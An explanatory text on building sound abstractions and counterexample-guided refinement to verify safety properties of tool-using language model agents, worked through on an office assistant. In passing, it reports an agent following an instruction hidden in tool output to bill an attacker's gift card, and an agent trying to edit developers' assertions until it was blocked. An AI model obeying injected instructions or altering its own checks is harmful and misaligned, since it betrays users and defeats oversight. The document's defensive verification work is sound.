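# Sound abstractions for checking properties of tool-using language model agents

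## Agents, safety properties and what makes an abstraction sound

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. A tool-using agent wraps a language model in an ordinary program, the harness, which builds the model's input (the prompt), parses the reply and carries out any requests in it, such as to read a file, run a command or send a message. These requests are called tool calls. The harness then puts the results in a new prompt and repeats the process. Some tool calls have effects that nobody can undo, so people who deploy agents want to know in advance that certain things will never happen, such as the agent mailing a confidential document to a stranger.

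Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves such claims, whereas testing checks only a sample of cases. Its best-known method is model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and reports whether any of them is bad. An agent has far too many states for that. A prompt of a thousand tokens (word fragments), each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^5000 possible values, and the agent's files and mailboxes add more states. So the checker has to work on a smaller model, in which one state stands for many real ones. An abstraction consists of this smaller model and the map from real states to its states. It is sound if the smaller model allows every behaviour of the real system. If any behaviour is missing, a property proved for the smaller model may not hold for the real system.

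This work is still new for language model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that was at once sound, complete (able to prove whatever is true), scalable, faithful to the meaning of the original requirement, and still useful to the person with a task to finish. Some errors arise when someone translates a requirement into formal language, before anyone builds an abstraction, and a sound abstraction can't correct them. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' formal translations of plain-language planning tasks had the right meaning.

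### The loop as a transition system

O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, gives a compact definition of an agent as a triple (S, p, h). S is the set of states. The prompt function p turns a state into a prompt. The harness function h takes a state and a model reply and returns the next state, or else one of two special outcomes: the agent has halted, or the computation runs on forever without reaching another model call. One turn then goes like this:

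1. The agent is in some state s, which holds the conversation so far, any stored notes and whatever else the harness keeps.
2. The harness computes the prompt p(s).
3. The model returns a reply c.
4. The harness computes h(s, c). It parses c, runs the tool call it finds there and stores the result, and the outcome is the next state.

Both p and h are deterministic, so the only randomness is in step 3, where the model assigns a probability to every possible reply to p(s). The probability of moving from s to s′ is the total probability of all replies c for which h(s, c) = s′. The code that parses, repairs or rejects a garbled reply is part of h. The model receives only the prompt, so two states with the same prompt have the same distribution of replies, even if they differ in data that the harness leaves out of the prompt.

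The harness code does not determine how a manager answers a request for approval or which emails arrive tomorrow. To keep h deterministic, the state has to include the outside world, including the manager. The alternative is to let h return a set of possible next states. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes roughly the second approach. The environment supplies an input at each step, and the analyst decides whether to assign probabilities to those inputs.

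Either way, the agent becomes a transition system, which is what model checkers work on. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, write it as (S, I, R), where S is again the set of states, I the set of states in which the system may start, and R the set of possible steps. For an agent, R contains the step from s to s′ if some possible reply, with some possible tool result, leads from s to s′. The definition does not specify which replies count as possible.

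### An office assistant

One example is an assistant that can read files, ask a manager for approval and send email outside the company. Its harness keeps two flags, "tainted" and "approved", and follows four rules.

| Tool call | When the harness executes it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary file | Always | The text enters the conversation |
| Read a confidential file | Always | The text enters the conversation and "tainted" becomes true |
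| Ask for approval | Always | If the manager agrees, "approved" becomes true |
| Send mail outside | Only if "tainted" is false or "approved" is true | The mail leaves the company |

Both flags start out false, and in this first version of the harness no rule ever resets them.

The company wants to guarantee that no mail goes outside if the assistant has read a confidential file since the last approval. If nobody has approved anything yet, the guarantee covers the whole run so far. The flags record only whether something has happened, but the guarantee depends on the order of events, so it takes some checking to tell whether the rule for sending is good enough.

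### Runs, traces and safety properties

A run is one complete execution of the agent, written as a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in an initial state and continues by steps in R. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and tool calls. Authors differ on how much a trace includes. Koohestani and colleagues define it as the sequence of inputs and actions, without the agent's internal state, so two runs with different internal states can have the same trace.

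The standard account of what it means for a system to have a property comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as a set of executions, namely the acceptable ones, and a system has the property if all its executions belong to the set. (Executions are infinite sequences in their treatment; one that stops just repeats its last state.) A safety property, an idea they trace to Leslie Lamport's work of 1977, is a property on which some "bad thing" never happens. Their exact definition is that P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P:

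σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. So a violation has a definite moment, and after that moment nothing can repair it. The office guarantee fits: once the mail has left, no later approval unsends it.

"The assistant eventually answers every request" is not a safety property, because an answer may still come after any delay, so no finite part of a run can show that the requirement has been violated. Alpern and Schneider call such requirements liveness properties, and they proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Checking safety alone leaves out something people want, since an assistant that never makes a tool call satisfies the office guarantee.

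Safety properties are easier to check when the system's state records the relevant history. For the assistant, we can add two variables to the state. The first, "uncleared", is true when the assistant has read a confidential file since the last approval. The second, "leaked", becomes permanently true if mail goes out while "uncleared" is true. Neither variable affects what the harness does, but together they turn a question about the order of past events into a question about single states, namely whether the system can reach a state in which "leaked" is true. The same method works for any safety property whose violations can be detected with a bounded amount of memory, so the checker need only look for bad states.

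### The abstraction map and the rule for abstract steps

Let α be a map from the concrete states S to a finite set of abstract states. For the office assistant, α might discard the whole conversation and keep only whether each of "tainted", "approved", "uncleared" and "leaked" is true, which leaves at most sixteen abstract states.

Now the abstract states need steps between them. The rule, which Koohestani and colleagues use for agents and Clarke, Grumberg and Long used for hardware and protocols, is generous:

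- There is an abstract step from a to b if at least one concrete state that α sends to a has a step to at least one concrete state that α sends to b.
- An abstract state is initial if at least one concrete state in it is initial.

Similarly, an abstract state is bad if it contains at least one bad concrete state. In each case, one concrete state or step is enough, even if the step is unlikely or the other merged states cannot take it.

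The model with exactly these steps is the most accurate one that α permits. Clarke, Grumberg and Long point out that computing it exactly can be as infeasible as exploring the original system, but that a model with these steps and others also suffices, because extra steps can only add behaviour. They built such approximations directly from the text of a program, without exploring its state space, and in this way checked a processor circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states. So the size of the concrete system is not in itself an obstacle, but they started from a complete text of the system, which an analyst of agents may lack.

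The underlying general theory is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The idea is to run a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves ("a positive number" instead of 7), with one map from concrete values to descriptions and another map back.

Predicate abstraction is the special case that matters most for agents. Graf and Saidi introduced it in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (1997). A predicate is a yes-or-no question about a concrete state. With n predicates, two concrete states map to the same abstract state when all n answers agree, so there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states. The office map above is a predicate abstraction with n = 4.

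Graf and Saidi also showed how a computer can find the abstract steps of a program with infinitely many states. For a given abstract state and program transition, an automatic theorem prover tries to prove that each predicate must be true after the transition, or that it must be false. If it proves either, the abstract successor records the result. Otherwise, the successor allows both values. The prover may fail because both values can occur or because it could not find a proof that exists. In either case, the abstraction loses some precision but remains sound.

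They tried this on the alternating bit protocol, a scheme for delivering messages over an unreliable channel, in which the lists of messages can grow without limit. Using predicates taken from the conditions in the program, the tool sent 34 queries to the prover and built a graph of five abstract states in 68 seconds. The graph was too coarse to prove the protocol correct until they added a predicate about the last message sent. Predicate abstraction later became a standard technique in software verification, and in 2022 the field's main conference, CAV, gave them an award for "pioneering work on predicate abstraction", according to Graf's account of the citation.

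### Why a proof on the small model carries over

A sound abstraction is useful for checking safety because if the abstract model has no path from an initial state to a bad state, then no run of the concrete system reaches a bad state.

To prove this, suppose the concrete system has a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ends in a bad state, and apply α to each state in it. Since s₀ is initial, α(s₀) is initial too. By the rule, each concrete step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ has a matching abstract step from α(sᵢ) to α(sᵢ₊₁). Since sₙ is bad, α(sₙ) is bad. The sequence α(s₀), α(s₁), …, α(sₙ) is therefore a path to a bad state in the abstract model, which contradicts our assumption that there is none.

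The argument relies on the completeness of the rule at every step. If a tool can return something that nobody anticipated, and the abstract model has no step for it, the argument fails at that step and the check may miss a violation. The argument doesn't depend on how a language model works, how large S is, or whether α is a sensible choice.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues state a stronger theorem in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). It covers every requirement, including some liveness properties, in a rich logical language that can express claims about all paths of a system but not the claim that some particular path exists. The theorem assumes that merged states agree on every basic fact the requirement mentions. For safety properties alone, this condition is unnecessary if a merged state is marked bad whenever any of the original states in it is bad.

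The converse does not hold, because a property can be true of the concrete system and false of the abstract model. The same paper gives the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into one abstract state, "go", turns the concrete step from green to yellow into a step from "go" to itself, so the abstract light can stay on "go" forever. The property "the light always turns red again" therefore holds for the concrete light but not for the abstract one.

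That is a liveness property, but the same problem can arise with safety properties. The real light never spends three steps in a row away from red, but the abstract light can, along the path red, go, go, go. Each step on that path corresponds to a real step, but the real light can't take them in sequence, because the first step turns it green, the second turns it yellow, and the third would need it to be green again. A violating path that the concrete system cannot follow is a spurious counterexample. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes this one, and counterexample-guided refinement finds such splits automatically in a loop.

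Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Merging every concrete state into a single abstract state with a step to itself gives a sound abstraction of any system. But if the system has any bad state, reachable or not, the abstract state is also bad, and the abstraction cannot be used to prove the system safe. It is harder to make an abstraction precise enough to be useful while keeping it sound.

### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

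The models so far show only whether a step is possible. It is often more useful to know how likely a bad event is, which requires a model with probabilities. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities, so any event has a single probability. A Markov decision process adds choices that have no probabilities attached, so an event has a lowest and a highest probability across the possible ways of making those choices.

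Suppose the office manager grants 70% of approval requests, and the assistant has read a confidential file, has no approval and has two tool calls left. If the model requests approval half the time and always sends the mail once it has approval, the system is a Markov chain and the probability that mail goes out is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If nothing is known about how the model picks its tool calls, the system is a Markov decision process. The probability then ranges from 0, if the model never requests approval, to 0.7, if it requests approval and sends the mail when the manager agrees.

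To compute the highest probability, a checker works backwards from the event:

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

For each action a available in state s, the calculation averages the highest probability of the event within the remaining k − 1 steps over the possible next states s′, weighted by how likely each one is. The largest of these averages is the highest probability of the event within k steps from s. The probability is 1 if the event has already happened, and 0 if it has not and no steps remain. Using a minimum in place of the maximum gives the lowest probability.

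The analyst chooses which behaviour to leave open. Koohestani and colleagues assign probabilities to the language model's choices and leave open any tool behaviour that nobody has modelled. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) instead assigns probabilities to the tools' behaviour, to be estimated from logs, and lets the agent do anything that a filter in front of the tools permits. Probabilities are harder to preserve in an abstraction than transitions alone, because the concrete states it merges seldom have the same transition probabilities.

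### Sound with respect to which system?

A soundness proof compares an abstract model with a concrete system, so whoever writes the proof has to define the concrete system. For an agent, there are three serious candidates.

One system to check is the harness combined with any model. The analysis treats every reply the harness could receive as possible, including replies that no existing model would give. A safety proof for this system still holds if the model changes or an attacker plants instructions in a file, because the proof doesn't rely on the model behaving well. The tool *Agentproof* (2026) takes a similar approach. It extracts the graph of an agent's workflow and checks it before deployment for defects such as a dead-end branch or a missing human approval step.

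The more the harness restricts the agent, the more such a proof can establish. O'Connor built agents whose harness restricts very little. It runs the model's reply as a program, and that program determines what the next turn looks like. The paper proves that an idealised version of the agent can get from a single state to any other state of the machine, given a suitable reply. If the proof must cover any model, an abstraction of such an agent can rule out almost nothing, and safety would have to come from limits on which tools the programs can reach.

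Another candidate is one particular model on a given distribution of tasks. The only possible steps are then those that follow from replies this model can give to prompts those tasks produce. A model that samples its replies usually gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so if tiny probabilities count, the possible steps are nearly the same as those of the harness with any model. Koohestani and colleagues assume that the model gives every permitted action a probability above zero, and mention dropping the zero-probability steps as the alternative. On their assumption, claiming that something never happens with this model is equivalent to claiming that it never happens in the harness with any model, and the choice of model affects only how likely each step is.

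The last candidate is the set of recorded runs. A finite model is sound for this set if it allows every recorded run, which is easy to achieve but guarantees nothing about the next run.

An experiment by Baheri and Wei shows that a safety result for one of these systems can fail for another. They built a file-system sandbox with two routes to harm. One was to gain write permission in a protected directory before anyone had confirmed the change, and then to write or delete. They logged 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that took neither route, and used the logs to compute a certificate for that agent alone. The certificate correctly put the agent's risk at zero, and it forbade no actions. When they ran an adversarial agent behind the same interface, it did harm with probability 1. A second method, which treated the frequencies in the logs as exact, failed in the same way because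 the harmful steps had never occurred in the logs, so their estimated probability was zero.

Their own method covers every agent that the filter admits. If the logs never show an action being taken from a given state, the method treats that action as maximally uncertain there. The filter it produced forbade 4.2% of the 96 combinations of state and action, kept the adversary's risk at zero and left the competent agent's success rate at 99%. The method needs a list of every possible outcome of each tool call. They note that listing extra outcomes is always safe, while omitting a possible one breaks the guarantee. The same rule applies to abstract steps. The percentages will not transfer, because the sandbox is tiny and they designed it, but the failure of the narrower certificate does not depend on the sandbox's size. Behaviour through the same interface also varied without a purpose-built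 adversary. When seven agents, six of them running small open-weights language models, ran without the filter, they ranged from never unsafe to unsafe in 84.7% of their 150 episodes.

Researchers use three main approaches to get a sound abstraction for agents, and these differ largely in which of these systems they cover. The first checks the surrounding program for every choice the model could make, so its conclusions apply to the harness with any model. The second learns a finite model from logs of recorded runs. Researchers who use it generally want a conclusion about a particular language model on future tasks, so they need a statistical argument to generalize from those runs. The third tracks an abstract state while the agent runs and checks each tool call against it. This changes the concrete system to a harness with a built-in runtime monitor, and the resulting claim holds for any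 model only if the monitor sees every tool call and the tracked state is correct.

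## Counterexample-guided refinement worked through on a small agent

It was easy to see which abstract state to split in the traffic light example, but it isn't in a larger model. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses the checker's false alarms to find the state to split. The idea goes back at least to work Kurshan published in 1994. Clarke and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2000, in the paper that contains the traffic light example.

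### The loop

1. Build a first abstraction from the text of the program. Two concrete states merge if no condition in the program, and no basic fact in the requirement, tells them apart.
2. Run a model checker on the abstract model. If no path leads to a bad state, the property holds for the concrete system and the work is done.
3. Otherwise the checker returns an abstract path to a bad state. Replay that path on the concrete system.
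4. If the replay reaches the end, the fault is real and the loop reports it. If the replay gets stuck, note the last abstract state it reached.
5. Split that abstract state, so that the concrete states in which the replay got stuck no longer share it with the ones that could have gone on.
6. Return to step 2 with the finer abstraction.

The replay follows a whole set of concrete states at once. For an abstract path a₁, …, aₙ, let S₁ be the initial concrete states that α sends to a₁. After that,

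Sᵢ = all states s′ with α(s′) = aᵢ that some state in Sᵢ₋₁ can step to.

If Sₙ contains anything, the concrete system can follow the path. If some Sᵢ is empty, it can't, and the counterexample is spurious.

A toy program in the same paper has a single variable with values 1 to 12, and the abstraction merges the values in threes. The checker returns a path through all four groups. Replaying that path on the program gives S₁ = {1, 2, 3}, S₂ = {4, 5, 6} and S₃ = {9}, but reaches no state in the fourth group, so the group to split is {7, 8, 9}. State 9 is a dead end because the system can reach it but can't go on to the fourth group. State 7 is misleading because the system never reaches it, yet its step into the fourth group put the false path into the abstract model. State 8 is irrelevant to the false path.

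The split has to separate 9 from 7, and 8 can go with either. With many irrelevant states, this freedom makes the smallest split hard to find. In the 2003 journal version of *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new abstract states is NP-hard. Their tool therefore puts the irrelevant states with the misleading ones and accepts a model that may be larger than necessary. On a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches (one-bit stores), which two leading model checkers had failed to verify, it found a previously unnoticed bug after three refinements.

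If the concrete system is finite, the refinement loop must end. Each round splits an abstract state, and every abstract state must contain at least one concrete state, so n concrete states allow at most n − 1 splits. For an agent with 10^5000 possible prompts, this bound is too large to be useful. The loop ends soon enough to be practical when the property depends on only a few facts.

For a program with unbounded memory, the loop may keep refining forever without finding a proof or a fault. Stopping early is still sound because every abstraction along the way allows all the concrete behaviour, so the result is an unresolved warning and never a false proof.

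### Two false alarms about the office assistant

The office assistant's harness keeps the flags "tainted" and "approved" and allows mail to be sent only if "tainted" is false or "approved" is true. The added variable "uncleared" is true when the assistant has read a confidential file since the last approval, and "leaked" becomes true if mail is sent while "uncleared" is true. The concrete system is the harness with any model. At every turn the model may request any one of the four tool calls, and the manager may agree or refuse.

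Suppose the first abstraction keeps only "uncleared" and "leaked". The recipe in step 1 would start with every condition in the harness, but a coarser start shows more of the refinement loop.

The checker returns a path of two calls, one that reads a confidential file and one that sends mail. The abstract model includes the second step because some concrete states with an unapproved reading do allow mail, those in which "approved" is still true from earlier. When the path is replayed, the assistant starts with both flags false. Reading the file makes "tainted" and "uncleared" true, and the harness then blocks the mail because "tainted" is true and "approved" is false. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and the state to split is the one with "uncleared" true. Its dead ends are the states in which the harness blocks mail, and its misleading states are those in which the harness allows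 it. The predicate that separates them is the harness's own condition, "sending is allowed".

With that predicate added, the checker returns the same two calls again, but through different abstract states. At the start of a run, "uncleared" is false and sending is allowed. The same is true just after an approval, so the abstraction merges the two states. After an approval, the assistant can read a confidential file and still be allowed to send, so the abstract model also allows this from the start.

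This time the replay fails one step earlier. After the reading, the path needs a state in which sending is allowed, and the real harness is in one where it isn't. The state to split is the start state, and "approved" tells the real start from the states that follow an approval. (A split removes the old sequence of abstract states. It doesn't promise that the same tool calls won't come back through the smaller ones.)

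### The real fault and the repair

With "approved" added, the checker returns a longer path: get approval, read a confidential file, send mail. The replay goes like this:

- The manager agrees, and "approved" becomes true.
- The assistant reads the file. "Tainted" and "uncleared" become true, and "approved" stays true because no rule resets it.
- The assistant requests the mail. The harness finds "approved" true and sends it, and "leaked" becomes true.

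Every step of the counterexample can be carried out on the concrete agent, so the fault is real. The rule for sending requires only that the manager has approved something at some point, while the guarantee requires approval since the assistant last read a confidential file. If the manager approves a harmless email in the morning, the rule lets the assistant send any confidential file it opens in the afternoon without further approval.

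Refinement cannot remove this path, because the harness can actually follow it, so somebody has to change the harness. *VeriGuard* (2025), a system that generates policy code for agents and then verifies it, automates a similar step. When its verifier finds that the code violates the formal constraints, the system uses the counterexample as feedback to revise the code or the constraints, and repeats this until the proof succeeds or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Revising the constraints is riskier than revising the code, because weakening a requirement can also make the proof succeed.

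The office assistant needs a one-line repair that makes the harness set "approved" back to false whenever the assistant reads a confidential file. This changes the concrete system, so the checker has to recompute the abstract steps. The four yes-or-no answers have sixteen possible combinations, but the new abstract model can reach only three of them from its starting state, and "leaked" is false in all three.

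| Abstract state | Read a confidential file | Manager approves | Request to send mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: no confidential reading, no approval | Go to "uncleared" | Go to "approved" | Mail leaves, no change |
| Uncleared: sending blocked | No change | Go to "approved" | Harness refuses, no change |
| Approved: no confidential reading since | Go to "uncleared" | No change | Mail leaves, no change |

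Reading an ordinary file leaves the state unchanged in every row, and so does a refusal by the manager. Mail can be sent only in the first and last rows, where "uncleared" is false, so "leaked" can never become true. The table covers every call in every state, so the result holds whatever the model does, even if it follows an instruction planted in a file. The result covers only these four tool calls, and doesn't extend to an assistant that also has a command line with network access, because that is a different concrete system.

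The predicate "approved" was needed to find the fault, but it isn't needed to prove that the repair works. In the repaired harness, the start state and the state after approval behave alike, because reading confidential data blocks mail from either one. Merging them again gives a sound model with two reachable states that still proves the guarantee.

### Impossible or merely unlikely

The first two counterexamples were removed because the harness makes them impossible, but the harness does allow the third. A developer might still want to remove it, arguing that the model in use never requests approval before it has read something and that the logs contain no such case. Deleting a step on those grounds would break the proof, because the abstract model would then omit a behaviour of the declared system.

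Narrowing the claim to this one model doesn't justify the word "never", since the model would still ask for approval first with some small probability. A claim about how likely the leak is may still be well worth having, but it needs a probability and evidence for it, and refining a probabilistic model takes other methods. Some tools for agents do use records of past behaviour here. For example, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) treats a path as spurious when the logs contain no support for it.

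Agents do make unlikely calls. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard between the model and its tools that executes a call only if the call meets the obligations of a policy written in the proof language Lean. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents without the guard executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. In one case, an agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a tool's output and billed a price difference to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. With the guard, agents executed no forbidden calls, as the design should ensure if every call passes through the guard.

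A small experiment by Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, illustrates the difference with a harmless fault. A small model kept writing its closing message twice, in different words. Joshi first added a sentence to the prompt telling it not to, then also reworded the tool result that prompted the repetition, with ten real runs for each option. Neither lowered the rate. A rule in the harness about what to display removed the repetition altogether. Joshi treats a model's reply as "a request, not a decision", and a counterexample should likewise be judged by whether the harness would carry out the request, regardless of whether the model would make it.

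### Where the loop has worked

The method's best-known success is SLAM, a project that Microsoft Research began in early 2000 to check whether C programs follow the rules for using an interface. Its main application was device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to printers, cameras and other hardware. Most drivers run inside the core of the operating system, so a faulty one can crash the whole machine. In *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*, Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) explain that drivers suited the method because they are fairly small, usually under 100,000 lines, and because most of the rules concern the order of operations and depend little on data. One set of rules also applies to thousands of drivers, which spreads the effort of writing it.

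SLAM abstracts a C program into a "Boolean program", which has the same branches, loops and procedure calls but only yes-or-no variables, each representing a predicate. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a retrospective from 2011, works through an example in which a program must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. The program acquires the lock if x > 0, does some work, and later releases it if x > 0. The first abstraction records only whether the program holds the lock. Because it omits x, each test of x > 0 can go either way, and the checker finds a path on which the program skips the acquisition and then releases a lock it doesn't hold.

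SLAM replays the path symbolically, using unknowns in place of particular values, and collects the conditions the unknowns must meet. The program can follow this path only if x > 0 is false at the first branch and true at the second. No value of x satisfies both conditions, so the path is spurious. SLAM takes the predicate x > 0 from the proof of that contradiction, adds it to the abstraction, and proves the program correct on the next round.

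Its refinement step is stronger than splitting a single abstract state because it guarantees that the same path through the program does not recur. On the office assistant, it would have had to eliminate both false alarms about "read, send" in one round.

A driver isn't a complete program, since Windows calls it and it calls Windows. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier added a main program that calls the driver's functions, and replaced the Windows functions with simplified stand-ins called stubs. A stub for a function that can succeed or fail allows both results. Ideally a stub permits everything the real function can do, because a proof about the driver may not hold if a stub leaves out some of that behavior.

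The loop is not guaranteed to end on C programs, but SLAM reached a definite result in over 96% of cases on large classes of drivers. During the development of Windows 7, the verifier ran after all the other tools had finished and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. The defects it reported were real 90% of the time for the older of two driver interfaces and 98% of the time for the newer. It could not handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, properties that depend on complicated data structures in memory, or concurrent programs. According to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*, the driver kit for Windows 24H2 no longer includes the verifier, and CodeQL becomes the main tool for analysing drivers.

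### A language model inside the loop

In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026) use a language model agent to carry out the refinement. The program they verify is ordinary C code, not the agent. Their "proof harness" is a test bed that isolates one C function, gives it arbitrary inputs and replaces the functions it calls with abstractions. It is unrelated to the harness around a language model.

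Their worked example is a function that adds a number to a counter and asserts that the counter rose by between 0 and 10. It gets the number from a second function, *toAdd*, which is supposed to make its input positive and cap it at 10. The agent produced four successive abstractions of *toAdd*:

| What the abstraction lets *toAdd* return | Counterexample | Replay with the real *toAdd* |
|---|---|---|
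| Any 16-bit number | Input 0, result −67 | Spurious |
| −10 to 10 | Input 0, result −4 | Spurious |
| 0 to 10, or −10 | Input 0, result −10 | Spurious |
| 0 to 10, or −10 if the input is the lowest 16-bit number | Lowest number, result −10 | Real fault |

The lowest signed 16-bit number is −32,768, and 32,768 doesn't fit in 16 bits. Reversing the sign therefore leaves it negative, and *toAdd* caps it at −10. So the refinement ended by finding a bug, as the office assistant's did in the third round.

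In the original loop, Clarke and colleagues change only the map α and then derive the abstract steps from the program, so a poorly chosen split only reduces precision. Here the agent proposes a restriction on what *toAdd* may return, and a wrong restriction would hide real behaviour. If the agent had skipped from the second row to "0 to 10", the checker could have declared the counter safe.

A "soundness guard" therefore checks every proposal by running the verifier on the real function with arbitrary inputs. If any result can fall outside the restriction, the agent has to try again. A "precision guard" replays each counterexample on the real code and sends the spurious ones back for another refinement. If the verifier finds no violation, the tool also checks that at least one execution finishes, because contradictory assumptions exclude every execution and make any property true.

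In the *toAdd* example the soundness guard rejected no abstractions, but Shanmuganathan and colleagues saw some language models propose wrong ones in early experiments. Using the agent's test beds, the verifier found all three historical bugs that the researchers had selected from two real projects, curl and libuv, and the precision guard stopped 11 false reports. With the developers' fixes applied, the verifier proved the libuv code safe but was inconclusive on the two curl cases. The agent also tried to edit the developers' assertions and look up earlier commits, until the researchers blocked both. Nothing guarantees that the agent makes progress or that the loop ends.

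Three bugs and a teaching example are a small sample. The division of labour is still sensible, because it doesn't matter how the agent comes up with a restriction as long as a separate program checks it against the real code.

### What the loop needs from an agent

SLAM and the proof-harness tool could replay a counterexample because they had the program's code and its exact meaning. For an agent, the language model's randomness doesn't prevent replay if the claim covers the harness with any model, because we can give the harness a ready-made reply that requests the mail and observe what the harness does.

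Joshi tests a desktop harness in much this way, with scripted replies in place of the model and a fake clock in place of real time, and requires three runs of the same script to produce identical recordings. The recordings differ from run to run if two tools run side by side and the harness records their results in order of completion. The office table also doesn't account for tools running side by side, because it assumes one call at a time. If a confidential reading is still in progress when the harness checks a mail, the flags may change in an order that matches no path in the table, and the proof does not cover that case.

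Replay is much weaker if the claim concerns one particular model. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) records every unpredictable input to an agent's run so that the run can be re-executed, and treats the model call as the only such input that can't be eliminated. Hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make them always pick the most likely word, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly, but a hosted model that doesn't make the dangerous call in one replay might still make it in another.

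Tools also make replay difficult, because replaying a run could send real mail. Shah leaves tools with side effects out of scope and uses imitations. For a proof, an imitation must allow everything the real tool might return, as a Windows stub must.

A single concrete run that reaches the violation proves the fault is real, but a run that gets stuck doesn't by itself show that the counterexample is spurious, because a different file or a different answer from the manager might have got through. This is why the definition of Sᵢ follows sets of states. For the office assistant a single run was enough, since the flags change in the same way whatever the file contains. If the harness decided by searching the text of the file, the replay would have to cover every possible text, as SLAM's symbolic execution covers every value of x.

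The method also needs a source of predicates. Clarke and colleagues take them from the conditions in the program and the requirement, and SLAM adds those it finds in proofs that a path is impossible. The office assistant was an easy case because both missing predicates were already in the harness, one as a flag and the other as the condition for sending. Many important facts about an agent have no corresponding flag or condition in the code. Whether a draft repeats something from a confidential file is a yes-or-no question about a concrete state, but no line of the office harness computes the answer.

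Someone could add that predicate by hand, and in principle it would separate the dead ends from the misleading states. But to use the split, the checker has to work out how each tool call changes the predicate's value. For "approved", it can determine this from the harness. For the draft, the value depends on what the model writes, and if any model is allowed, a reply could make it either true or false. The abstraction therefore has to permit both values after every turn. It is still sound, but the split rules nothing out, so the next round returns the same counterexample.

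## Checking the program around the model for every choice it could make

The first approach to sound abstraction allows the model to give any reply and relies only on the harness's rules. The last proof did this for the repaired office assistant, and the same approach applies to agents in general. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), which concerns packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, makes the most pessimistic assumption by treating the model as an adversary restricted only by the tool interface.

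Such a proof still holds if the model is replaced or someone plants an instruction, but it may not hold if the description of the harness or the tools is wrong. It also can't show that the emails the assistant sends are accurate, because it assumes the model may reply with anything, including nonsense.

### How much the harness remembers

The checker could leave out the office assistant's conversation because the harness uses only its two flags to decide what to carry out. Other harnesses keep task lists, notes or files and act on their contents. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani and colleagues) classifies agents by this lasting memory and proves which traces each class can produce. The inputs and actions in these traces come from finite lists, so anyone applying the results must first group free-text arguments into finitely many cases.

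They illustrate the classes with three designs for an agent that books flights.

| Memory | Booking agent | Possible traces | What an algorithm can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of slots | Asks for destination, date and budget, then confirms and books | Regular: a finite state machine recognises them | Whether the agent can reach a bad state, and with what probability |
| A stack, where the last item in is the first out | Sets the trip aside to check a calendar, then returns to it, to any depth | Context-free: recognising them takes a finite state machine with a stack | Whether the agent can reach a bad state, but not, in general, whether two agents have the same traces |
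| Files or notes that can grow forever, open to reading and writing anywhere | Searches, takes notes and refines its search without limit | Recursively enumerable: a program can list them one after another, perhaps forever | In general, not even whether the agent can reach a bad state |

The result for the first class depends on a condition that they call "exact for control". Suppose α merges two concrete states c and c′. The condition requires that, for every input a,

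{(α(c₁), u) : c steps to c₁ on input a with action u} = {(α(c₁′), u) : c′ steps to c₁′ on input a with action u}

So two merged states must allow the same actions on the same input, and those actions must lead to the same abstract states. The traffic light abstraction that merges green and yellow into "go" fails this test, because green can only lead to "go" and yellow can only lead to red. The repaired office assistant passes if α merges the start state with the state after an approval, since every call has the same effect in both states.

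The proof builds a finite state machine from the abstract states and their steps. Every concrete run gives a path through the machine, by the same argument that makes an abstraction sound. If the abstraction is exact, every path through the machine is also a real trace. The agent can follow the path from a concrete initial state because, at each step, all the concrete states merged into the current abstract state can match the next abstract step. A checker working on an exact abstraction therefore never returns a spurious counterexample.

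For agents with a stack, the construction is the same except that the machine also has a stack. For the third class, a program can list an agent's traces by simulating it on longer and longer inputs. Conversely, for any set of traces that a program can list, some agent with unlimited notes produces exactly that set. No algorithm can therefore always tell whether such an agent reaches a bad state, because that algorithm would solve the halting problem.

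This rules out a method that works for every agent in the class, but particular agents may still be easy to check. If the office assistant also kept a notebook with no size limit, it would belong to the third class, but the same proof of its guarantee would still hold because the rule for sending mail doesn't depend on the notebook. A limit on storage or steps puts any agent in the finite class, but a finite system with 10^5000 prompts is no easier to search. Checking is easier when the harness's decisions depend on little information.

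An agent's class also depends on how the agent is set up, so the framework alone doesn't determine it. An agent that rereads only a fixed window of its history may have a finite model, but may no longer have one if it is given a file it can reread at will. Koohestani and colleagues add that several agents with finite memory still form a finite system together, but if they share an unlimited store, the group falls in the third class.

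### Searching a workflow graph

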